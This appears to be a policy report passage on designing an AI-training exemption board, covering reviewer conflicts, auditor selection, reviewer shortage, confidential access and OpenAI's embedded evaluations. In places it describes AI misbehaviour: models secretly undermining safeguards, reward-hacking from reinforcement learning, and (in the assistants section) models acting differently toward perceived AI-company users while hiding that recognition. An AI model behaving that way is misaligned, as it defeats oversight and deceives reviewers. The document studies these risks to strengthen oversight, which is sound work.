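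A cooling-off period has to apply after service as well as before it. In *Hidden conflicts?*, an investigation for the journal Science, Piller (2018) looked at 107 doctors who had sat on FDA panels. Forty later received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from makers of the drugs they had voted on or from those makers' competitors, and 26 of the forty received more than $100,000. The investigation doesn't show that anybody voted in hope of a reward, and companies have good reasons to hire leading specialists. But a disclosure form that covers only existing ties would miss all of this money.

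Blind trusts do little to remove the conflicts of interest created by the most valuable AI holdings. A reviewer who puts shares in a single private developer into a trust knows what the trust contains, and the trustee may not find a buyer for months. The reviewer should sell the shares before hearing any case or stay off the voting panel.

An exemption board's ban should cover salaries, shares, options, consulting and job talks involving any frontier developer or major chip or cloud supplier, and it should extend to members' spouses and dependants. Members should only have to disclose diversified funds, which are hard to avoid and create a much weaker incentive. A two-year cooling-off period before and after service seems reasonable, though no evidence from AI supports a particular length and stricter rules shrink the pool of qualified people. Members with other ties should be recused from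 particular cases, and the ethics officer should decide which.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer?

All of these rules are weak if the developer picks its own reviewer. A company that can choose among ten honest auditors will tend to choose the most lenient one, and the other nine will notice that leniency gets auditors hired. This can happen even if none of the ten has shares in the company, a job offer from it or a friend who works there.

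AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues against independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to certify developers. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain such bodies, and Connecticut has authorised a trial with up to five. Under these schemes, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Supporters argue that private specialists understand AI better than legislators do and that competition keeps their standards current, but the organisations would be competing for the developers' business.

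Developers want to keep some control over outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers engaging outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Developers do know when a test will be informative, but they also know when the results will embarrass them. An applicant with that discretion could schedule the assessment before adding the reinforcement learning that makes its model dangerous.

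Evaluators can avoid a financial conflict of interest by refusing payment from developers, as METR does, but they then depend on donors. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as in older industries. Tech Policy Press points out that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they assess. Developers could fund fair payment without creating this dependence if someone else decided who received the money.

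An experiment in India suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

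The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from random assignment alone. It is also much easier to measure smoke a second time than to reassess a safety case. The experiment is still the strongest evidence that how auditors are selected and paid affects what they report, and an exemption board could copy most of its design.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar institution for AI, which would accredit and fund evaluators so that companies no longer choose them. The clearinghouse would become a target for lobbying, since one accreditation decision could affect every later assessment. Assigning evaluators at random from its list would reduce the value of influencing any single case.

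AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster has good reason to examine the developer carefully. This should work for moderate accidents, but it is much less convincing for the harms that justify a moratorium, because a catastrophe could cost far more than the insurer could pay. Governments may also choose to insure their own national projects. The board could ask for insurance as well as a safety case, but an insurer's willingness to cover a project would be poor evidence that the worst outcomes are unlikely.

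Board members with no ties could still be misled by evidence from people who have them. The institute's safety case will include reports from outside testers, whom the institute would normally hire itself. The board should pick those testers by lot from a list of qualified organisations. The institute would pay a standard fee into a fund before it knew who the testers were, and the fund would pay them the same amount whatever they found. To check their work, the board could have a second group repeat a sample of the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

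## Are there enough qualified reviewers outside the developers?

Choosing testers by lot works only if the list of qualified testers is long enough. In late 2026 there are probably enough qualified people outside the developers to review about 20 requests a year in depth. But hiring them would take many staff away from other safety organisations, and few of these reviewers have trained a frontier model.

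### How many people work outside the developers?

METR had about 35 employees in September 2026, according to Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges, a critic, thinks only a tiny fraction of them work directly on evaluating models, and argues that such a small group can't check a company with thousands of employees. Comparing headcounts is a little unfair, since an auditor doesn't need one reviewer for every engineer. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, suggests a better test in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* He wants the audit team to mirror the development team role for role, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. A few dozen people could pass that test if the board chose them to cover every role.

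Developers already use a good part of this small workforce. Anthropic has brought six METR employees into its offices, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That is about a sixth of METR's staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

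The AI Evaluator Forum's membership gives a rough estimate of how many qualified reviewers work outside the developers. If all twelve member organisations were as large as METR, they would employ 420 people. If a third of them could judge some part of a safety case, there would be 140 reviewers. But the Forum wants every frontier company to embed several evaluation organisations. Three teams of six at each of five companies would take 90 reviewers, leaving 50 for everything else, including the board. Only METR's headcount and the team size are based on evidence, so the true figure could easily be half or double.

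Counting organisations also overstates how many separate groups there are. Bak-Coleman found that the same names recur across the Forum's members. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, was its chief operating officer, and was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff.

Governments employ a second pool of qualified people at AISI, its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), and the EU's AI Office. These people would make good state delegates. They would have to leave their governments to become independent members, but those governments need them and might not let them return. The board could invite them to help with particular tests, but it shouldn't count them as available reviewers.

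Pay is one reason it is hard to move people from developers to evaluators. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, so like government institutes they have no shares to offer. Companies value this expertise highly. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Some people evidently care about more than money, but a board that relies on such people will have trouble filling its less interesting posts.

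### Why the knowledge sits with developers

The first reason is the cost of computation. A $500,000 set of 16 H100 chips, a large purchase for a university department, would need about 36 years to complete the medical institute's run. Ten times as many chips would still need more than three years. An academic who has overseen a run of that size almost certainly did so at a developer or in partnership with one. Academics can study the mathematics of training and experiment on small models, but they seldom see what breaks when thousands of chips run for months.

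Outsiders can't gain the expertise they lack just by reading, because developers keep the details of training secret. Anthropic describes its compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and gives this as one reason for granting evaluators access instead of publishing everything. Engineers who leave a developer take with them years of unpublished lessons, including those from failures, which companies rarely write about.

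Outside evaluators have plenty of experience, but mostly with nearly finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in September, and could read the model's written reasoning on two of them. An evaluator could do this work well for years without seeing a training plan, which is all an exemption board would have at first. Work on the embedded teams that started this autumn is therefore valuable training for a future board's reviewers, whatever the teams find.

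Knowledge of training also goes out of date quickly. At the pace METR found in OpenAI's loss figures, someone who left the work for two years would miss as much improvement as used to take 15 years. A moratorium should slow this down, and a security specialist's understanding of how insiders steal files will probably stay useful longer than an engineer's sense of which reinforcement learning tasks teach a model to cheat.

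### The departures of 2026

Several well-placed people left the developers in 2026, but their departures may not solve the shortage of outside reviewers. Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused both companies of "playing with our lives", as BNN Bloomberg reported in *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

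Some of those who left now scrutinize the developers from outside. Benton (2026) announced a move to METR in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, and argued that governments won't restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research at about the same time, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

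On 8 October Yoshua Bengio asked others to leave frontier AI companies too. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) concedes that staff at the developers have "vastly more information and resources" than the public and that this is a real reason to stay. But Bengio thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with making the next model easier to ship. Coxon said colleagues who stayed had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own part of it safe.

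Some people who leave AI developers in response to Bengio's call could still be unsuitable as reviewers, because he is recruiting for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. If LawZero needed a large training run during a moratorium, it would have to apply to the board like any other developer. An engineer who had left OpenAI for LawZero would then have a new conflict of interest, and Bengio would have one too. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, so their delegates would also have a stake in its request.

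People who leave developers to work for evaluators enlarge the pool, but they bring conflicts of interest. Benton still has friends at Anthropic and would have to sell any shares. An applicant might also object to Benton's published view that the industry is leading society into unprecedented danger. That opinion shouldn't disqualify anyone, since many people who know the field well share it. Having worked for a developer is a better reason for caution, because it could bias a reviewer for or against that company.

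The people who leave developers over safety are often the ones who would have written the blunt dissenting report that OpenAI's guidelines call for. If they all leave, the applicants' safety cases will get worse and the board will have more mistakes to find. A board with the power to refuse requests still gains on balance when these people become reviewers, because they can stop a training run that they could only have criticised as employees. Without such a board, it is much less clear that leaving helps.

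### How many reviewers would the board need?

The number of full-time reviewers needed depends on how many requests arrive each year and how many person-months each review takes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, a total of 24 person-months. Reviewing 20 requests a year at the same depth would take 480 person-months, or 40 full-time reviewers, which is more people than METR employs in total.

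Existing work suggests two less thorough levels of review. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, and Apollo spent three days on GPT-6 Astra. The table assumes a team of six for each.

| Requests a year | Four months each | Six weeks each | Three days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 reviewers | 14 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 120 | 42 | 4 |
| 200 | 400 | 138 | 14 |

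These figures are minimums, because they leave no time for holidays, training or work on earlier permits. If reviewers spent ten months of the year on new cases, the 40 would become 48.

Even four months may be too short for a full review. Apollo's six people will look at one subject, whether models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or their successors. They won't assess whether a thief could copy the weights, or whether medicine needs the model. If the medical institute's request needed six people for four months on each of four subjects, it would take 96 person-months, and 20 such requests a year would take 160 reviewers. But Apollo will examine real training records and run its own experiments, while a board reviewing a plan would at first have less to examine.

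Screening would save far more labour than shortening every review. Suppose the board gets 200 requests a year, has six people spend three days on each, and gives the 20 most serious the full four months. It would need 14 reviewers for the screening and 40 for the full reviews, or 54 altogether instead of 400. The danger is that screeners may approve a dangerous application because it looks routine. If they can't clear an application in three days, the board should either refuse it or send it to full review. It should also send a few randomly chosen applications that seem harmless to full review, to learn what the screeners miss.

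A two-year cooling-off period before and after service makes the shortage worse. Suppose the board has 40 reviewers, all from developers, who each serve four years, so it replaces ten each year. At any time, 20 people are waiting to start and another 20 have finished but can't yet return to industry. Keeping 40 reviewers at work therefore keeps 80 people out of industry.

| Length of term | People serving | People waiting before or after | Total |
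|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Four years | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Eight years | 40 | 20 | 60 |

Long terms use people more efficiently, but a reviewer at the end of an eight-year term would not have worked at a developer for ten years. A four-year term looks like a fair compromise, especially if reviewers get regular practice.

The rule would cause the most trouble at the start. Benton left Anthropic in late August 2026 and couldn't vote until late August 2028. A board set up tomorrow under a strict rule would have no voting member who had worked at a developer in the past two years while it decided its first cases and set precedents. It could let recent leavers answer written questions without voting, as it would with other conflicted specialists, and give votes on training methods to people who left earlier. The board would lose some expertise, but that is better than suspending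 the rule for the people whose loyalty to a developer is most recent.

### Paying for reviewers

Funding is probably the easiest part of the shortage to fix. A proposal in Tech Policy Press in July 2025 would have each leading AI company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. At 2025 spending levels, this came to about $10 million to $50 million per company. If five companies each paid $10 million a year, the fund could spend $1.25 million a year on each of 40 reviewers. The $200 million for LawZero would pay 40 people $500,000 a year for ten years, so governments can evidently raise this much money when they choose to.

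A levy on capital spending would work better in a growing industry than during a moratorium, when companies that can't start large runs may buy fewer chips. The board's income would then fall while its work continued. A levy on the computing capacity a company already owns would provide steadier income. Developers should owe it whether or not they apply to train a model, because a board funded by application fees has a reason to encourage applications. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks governments and industry to make sure that evaluators have funding, so at least one developer accepts the principle, though not this levy.

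The board could match developers' salaries but not their stock grants, and giving reviewers shares in the companies they judge would defeat its purpose. Cash might be enough for many people. Benton moved to a nonprofit without any such inducement, and a reviewer who can retire comfortably has less reason to try to please a future employer. But the board would also be bidding against METR and AISI for the same few people and could take their staff, so high pay helps most when it attracts people from the developers.

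The moratorium would make qualified reviewers easier to hire. If large training runs become illegal, the engineers who run them will have much less to do, and the board could hire them for less than they cost today. They may be the largest source of new reviewers. Developers would presumably try to keep their best engineers for when the moratorium ends, and some would assign them to write exemption requests. The board should therefore recruit in the first weeks, before developers find these engineers other work.

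### Training and borrowing people

Training programmes can turn experts from related fields into reviewers. Aviation safety engineers already know how to find flaws in an argument. They would need to learn how models behave, which is probably quicker than teaching an AI researcher a safety engineer's habits. Trainees also need practice in training models. The board could buy 16 H100s and have each group plan a run of 10^22 FLOP, write down what it expects, and complete the run in about a week. The MIRI draft would allow this without permission. Small runs don't show every problem that occurs in large ones, but people who have just seen their own forecast fail tend to read an applicant's forecast more sceptically. The two-year wait before service would be a good time for this.

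Consulting firms have far more staff than the nonprofits. Accenture already evaluates Anthropic's models, and Curi reports that Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI complained that many evaluations measure only performance and miss problems such as how often a model writes vulnerable software. These firms could supply security specialists quickly. But they also sell other services, and a firm that hopes to advise a developer has a reason to review it leniently. Tech Policy Press gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

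In a secondment, an employer lends someone for a fixed period and usually keeps their job open. An engineer on secondment from a developer would have very recent knowledge, but their salary and career would depend on the developer, so the board shouldn't let them vote. The board could also send its own reviewers to work with a developer's training team for a few months, while continuing to pay them itself. Chiodo warns that auditors with a badge and a desk start going to the staff drinks on Friday and then find it hard to criticise their friends. Reviewers who return from a developer should therefore not judge its requests for some time. A board with 40 reviewers could manage this, but one with seven would be left with gaps.

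Retired engineers have no next job to protect, which removes one of the hardest conflicts of interest to police. But frontier training is too new to have many retired specialists, and those who got rich early are likely to have kept their shares. Retirees are better suited to the board's other seats, because a former nuclear inspector or bank security chief needs less knowledge of recent models and might stay for a full eight-year term.

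Sharing a roster between countries would reduce duplication. The same biosecurity specialist could serve the treaty board, the EU's AI Office and a national regulator, instead of each hiring its own and keeping them half busy. A shared roster would also bring in Chinese engineers with frontier experience. Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese laboratories could review each other's models. Curi reports that some people thought this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. The same competition would make a laboratory's own staff poor judges, but a Chinese engineer who had left the industry could serve as a reviewer. Sharing a roster doesn't create any experts, however, and if three institutions each count the same 50 people, all three will run short when they are busy at the same time.

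### AI assistants for reviewers

An AI system could read the documents that nobody has time for. Chiodo says an auditor given a million documents can get no more done than one given none. The system could find every passage on reinforcement learning in the medical institute's application, check the arithmetic, trace each claim to its evidence, and list what changed since the last draft. It couldn't replace conversations with the engineers, which Chiodo thinks auditors need most. It also shouldn't judge whether the training run is worth its risks, because models did so badly on *TASTE*.

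The saving is useful but limited. If reviewers spend half their time on documents and an assistant halves that time, the board needs 30 reviewers instead of 40. If checking the assistant's work takes half of the time saved, the board needs 35.

The board must know who built any AI assistant it uses. It should never use an applicant's model to review that applicant's plan, because the developer would be supplying the tool that looks for its own mistakes. A rival's model is also a problem, because the rival could gain from a rejection and might learn trade secrets from the plan. The safest choice is a model that the board runs on its own isolated computers, with weights that only the board can change. Some evaluators make their own tools, such as Transluce's Docent, which helps people analyse how AI agents behave. The board would still have to ask which company's language model the tool relies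 on and what that company would gain from the outcome.

Assistants may also behave differently when they recognise their user. Krywko describes a Transluce study from August that kept the tasks the same and changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. An assistant might therefore perform best when the board is obviously testing it, so tests should use the same accounts and format as real cases.

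The board could test the assistant by planting mistakes in old applications, such as a missing training stage or a citation that doesn't support its claim, and counting how many it finds. For new applications, where nobody knows the number of mistakes, the board could borrow a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose human reviewers find 12 flaws in the institute's safety case, the assistant independently finds 10, and eight appear on both lists. The assistant found two-thirds of the flaws that the humans found. If it also found two-thirds of all the flaws, its 10 imply a total of

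12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Together they have found 14 different flaws, so about one remains. This estimate is too low if people and the assistant tend to miss the same flaws, and the most dangerous flaws may well be those that both find hard to see. The method also fails if the humans see the assistant's list first, so they should finish their own before reading it. This double reading takes up reviewers' time, so a short-staffed board will be tempted to skip it. The board could do it in full for a random fifth of requests and for every request for a run above a set size.

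## How can a board examine a secret training plan?

Reviewers can judge the medical institute's plan only if the institute shows it to them, and anyone who reads it could leak it. A leak would hurt the institute's business. It would also help other people build stronger models while staying under the moratorium's FLOP ceiling, because a good training method gets more capability out of each operation.

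### What would the reviewers need to see?

| Material | Why the board needs it | What a leak could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | To learn which methods the run will use | Rivals get years of engineering, and FLOP limits become less effective |
| Training data | To find harmful material, or data unrelated to medicine | Patients lose their privacy, and poisoners might get useful toxicology |
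| Reinforcement learning environments | To check what the model will earn rewards for | Rivals copy costly tasks, and future models may train on the answers |
| Earlier checkpoints (saved copies of a model) | To test a real model | Anyone with a copy can run it and train away its safeguards |
| Monitoring records | To learn what went wrong in earlier runs | Attackers learn what the monitors miss |
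| Conversations with staff | To hear about problems that nobody wrote down | Critics may lose their jobs, and rivals learn whom to recruit |

Checkpoints need the strictest protection, because nobody can recall a stolen one. At two bytes per parameter, the institute's 200-billion-parameter model would take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. But the board rarely needs its own copy, because it can run its tests on the institute's computers and take away only the scores.

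The training data pose a different problem because no one could read them all. Fifteen trillion tokens is roughly 11 trillion words, or about 375,000 years of full-time reading. Reviewers could read a random sample instead, but it can miss a lot of harmful text. If they read 3,000 random documents and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one document in 1,000 is harmful. If the documents are of similar length, the data could still contain up to 15 billion harmful tokens, as much text as tens of thousands of chemistry textbooks.

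The board therefore has to search the whole dataset by computer, which it can do without taking the data away. Its staff write a search program, the institute checks that the program reports only counts and short excerpts, and both sides watch it run on the institute's machines.

Reviewers also need proof that the institute will train on the same data and code that they examined. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, can provide it. The board can keep the hash, which reveals practically nothing about the file's contents. Inspectors can calculate it again on the day training starts to check for changes, because changing even a single letter in the file changes the hash.

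### The access clauses in the MIRI draft

Article IV of the MIRI agreement contains a basic version of such rules. Staff of the treaty's technical body, the CTB, get supervised access to the code and data, with a log of their access and safeguards against copying. They can work at the training facility or through a secure system the CTB has approved. Inspectors may not take data or electronic storage devices away from the facility. Scher and colleagues intend these limits to protect information such as health records, classified data and trade secrets.

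The most useful clause lets the CTB refuse a training run if it doesn't have enough access. But the CTB doesn't have to refuse, so a government could press it to accept less. An exemption board should be required to refuse any request whose evidence it can't examine.

The draft doesn't specify who keeps the log. An applicant who could read it would learn which files had worried the reviewers, so the board should keep the log itself until it has decided.

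The list of required material has gaps too. It doesn't mention reinforcement learning environments, which a lawyer could argue are neither code nor data. It also omits monitoring records from earlier runs, though the CTB may request "any additional documentation". Reviewers need to talk to the engineers as well as read documents. The agreement relies on interviews to police banned research, but Article IV gives reviewers no right to question the team behind a proposed run.

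Two other clauses weaken the protection. Inspectors can't remove data, but the state must give the CTB checkpoints on request, including the finished model. The CTB could end up with a copy of every monitored model in the world, which would make it a very attractive target for thieves. The draft requires "robust security practices" and leaves the details of monitoring to an annex.

The CTB must also share information about declared runs with the United States and China, to support their own verification. The clause doesn't limit what the CTB shares. If a French laboratory applied, the United States and China might both receive its methods, while France would have no right to receive theirs. An American laboratory's plan could go to the Chinese government. The two governments could check most of what matters using the run's size, location, dates and hashes, so the treaty should limit automatic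 sharing to those.

Even the whitelist of approved techniques could reveal secrets. Developers have to know what is on it, so if an applicant's new method were added, every competitor would learn that the method exists and is worth using. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks exposing sensitive information, but consider the risk worth taking to prevent superintelligence.

### What developers promised in September 2026

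Developers have started to let outsiders see some of this material, though they choose how much. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access close to an employee's. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI said outside groups could assess its models during training, but it named no partners and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

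The White House then secured a more general commitment. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems.
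2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms similarly. The accord's fourth layer is its most useful part as a model for an exemption board, because it lets auditors report a problem to someone other than the people who caused it. But a company could still claim to have met the third layer after hiring an auditor and showing them very little.

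### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The following terms come from Transluce and from the announcements that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Evaluator | Main question | What it can examine | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
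| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests missed? | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | The first phase covers one run |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents | It can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Can a model's internal workings reveal problems during training? | The insides of models | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

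An exemption board can learn the most from Apollo's terms. Six people from Apollo have four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their safeguards, that models do not do this even in demanding tests, that they have not done it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

OpenAI may redact confidential information from the reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can also publish what an employee says in conversation if it finds independent proof or if OpenAI formally attests to the claim. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, a gap in the logs could be the proof. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report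 the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

These rules protect a company from careless remarks and gossip, but they also let it decide how credible its own employees are. An exemption board could decide without attestation by asking the institute to respond to the engineer's statement, looking at the logs, and refusing the run if doubts remained.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce can ask for more access at any time. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Every board should copy this rule. Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report. The agreement also requires OpenAI to approve Transluce's embedded staff, which a board should not copy. Security checks are reasonable, but an applicant who could reject reviewers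 would be tempted to reject the best ones. The institute could instead raise any objection with the board's ethics officer.

### Do the agreements fulfil the pledge?

The November terms fall well short of employee-like access, as Transluce says of its own pilot. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that the scopes were narrow and that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. Even Apollo must include OpenAI in any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. None of the evaluators can read staff messages on Slack.

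Reviewers could learn a lot from a company's Slack about problems that never reach a formal report, but they would also see personal messages and unrelated trade secrets. A board could reasonably settle for searching messages about the training run under review. It should be less willing to compromise on interviews, because an engineer who needs the company's approval to speak will probably say less.

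OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also said evaluators can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". This is a fair defence of a first attempt that no law required, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

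The dispute worsened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" and an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued. According to a Nightingale memo, the access was insufficient to test the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. Apollo had already said the pilot didn't meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports.

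If Meinke is right, the access is narrower than what OpenAI announced in November, which included several models and checkpoints even in the first stage. Chen's phrase "initial access" suggests that more may follow. Either way, Apollo's team can't make the company decide sooner, and it has only four months. Even an exemption board, which could withhold permission, should agree on the list of material before the review starts, to avoid disputes about scope halfway through.

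Access during training is worth this trouble. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model alone would not reveal these risks.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees need to know what they may tell an outside reviewer. The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September shows what can happen when the rules are unclear. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company later described a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but gave no details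 and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak, who was METR's technical contact during that investigation, gives a different account. He says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. The other two cases seem to be about something else. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the researchers' joint letter, she had the access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported a sensitive message within minutes of opening it.

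In the letter, Korbak and colleagues deny leaking to the press and say they believed all their outside contacts were part of their jobs. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. The researchers also say OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. They feared that the company might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

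Outsiders can't tell who is right without OpenAI's evidence. A company is entitled to punish real breaches of confidentiality, and the three researchers naturally describe their own conduct favourably. But an employee who reads about Korbak's case could easily conclude that it is safest to give evaluators short answers. That would damage a board's reviews even if OpenAI's decision was justified.

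The treaty should give employees written permission to answer any question from the board about a proposed run, and should forbid developers to punish them for answering. Reviewers should be able to talk to employees without a manager present. If an employee wants to hand over something the board hasn't asked for, the ethics officer could receive it first and decide whether the reviewers need it. A developer could still dismiss an employee who sent its code to a rival.

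### How managed access works for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997, has detailed rules for inspecting places full of secrets. One state can demand an inspection of a suspected site in another, called a challenge inspection, and the MIRI draft borrows this idea. The inspected site might be an innocent factory with valuable trade secrets or a military base. The convention handles this through managed access, which works roughly as follows:

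1. The inspected state briefs the inspectors and can point out sensitive areas that it considers unrelated to the suspicion.
2. The two sides negotiate how much the inspectors will see. The state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers.
3. The state may limit chemical analysis to whether particular listed chemicals are present, so that the results don't reveal its other products.
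4. It may let the inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to an area.
5. If it withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object has nothing to do with the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover or let the inspectors look in from the doorway.
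6. The inspectors' report assesses how much access they got and whether it was enough for their task.

Several of these methods would suit a training plan. The institute could cover the names of patients and business partners. A program that reports only whether the data contain certain toxins resembles the restricted chemical analysis. Reviewers could also select reinforcement learning environments at random. If 20 of the institute's 1,000 environments were flawed, reviewers who picked 100 would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If only one were flawed, the chance would be 10%, so the board should also examine the riskiest environments.

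The comparison is weaker where nobody knows what to look for. Chemists have lists of dangerous compounds, but no equivalent list exists for the ingredients of a dangerous model, and the part an applicant considers irrelevant may matter most. The burden of proof also differs, because a state under a challenge inspection has to make reasonable efforts to dispel a suspicion, whereas the institute is asking for an exception to a ban. If it can't show that a covered item is harmless, the board should refuse the run. No state appears ever to have demanded a challenge inspection, so there is little practical experience to draw on.

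### The Confidentiality Annex

A separate annex to the convention sets rules for handling the information inspectors obtain. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, may request only the minimum information it needs. Each job description specifies how much confidential information the employee may see. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last through their employment and for five years afterward. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about that state.

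States can mark their own information as confidential, and so can the OPCW's Director-General. Staff classify it by sensitivity and share it only with people who need it for their work. Where possible, they store it in a form that doesn't identify the facility. Inspectors must not record information they learn by accident if it is unrelated to compliance. The OPCW can also convert a report into a less sensitive form before sending it to other states.

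If information leaks, the OPCW's Director-General investigates, either after a state complains or when there is enough evidence of a breach. The Director-General can discipline the employee responsible and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity. A special commission handles disputes between a state and the OPCW. The OPCW isn't liable for what its staff leak.

An exemption board could adopt most of these measures with little change. Job descriptions that limit access would be especially useful, because they establish who may see a file before anyone becomes curious about it. Storing applications under code numbers would help less, since few developers could propose a very large run and specialists would often guess which one had applied.

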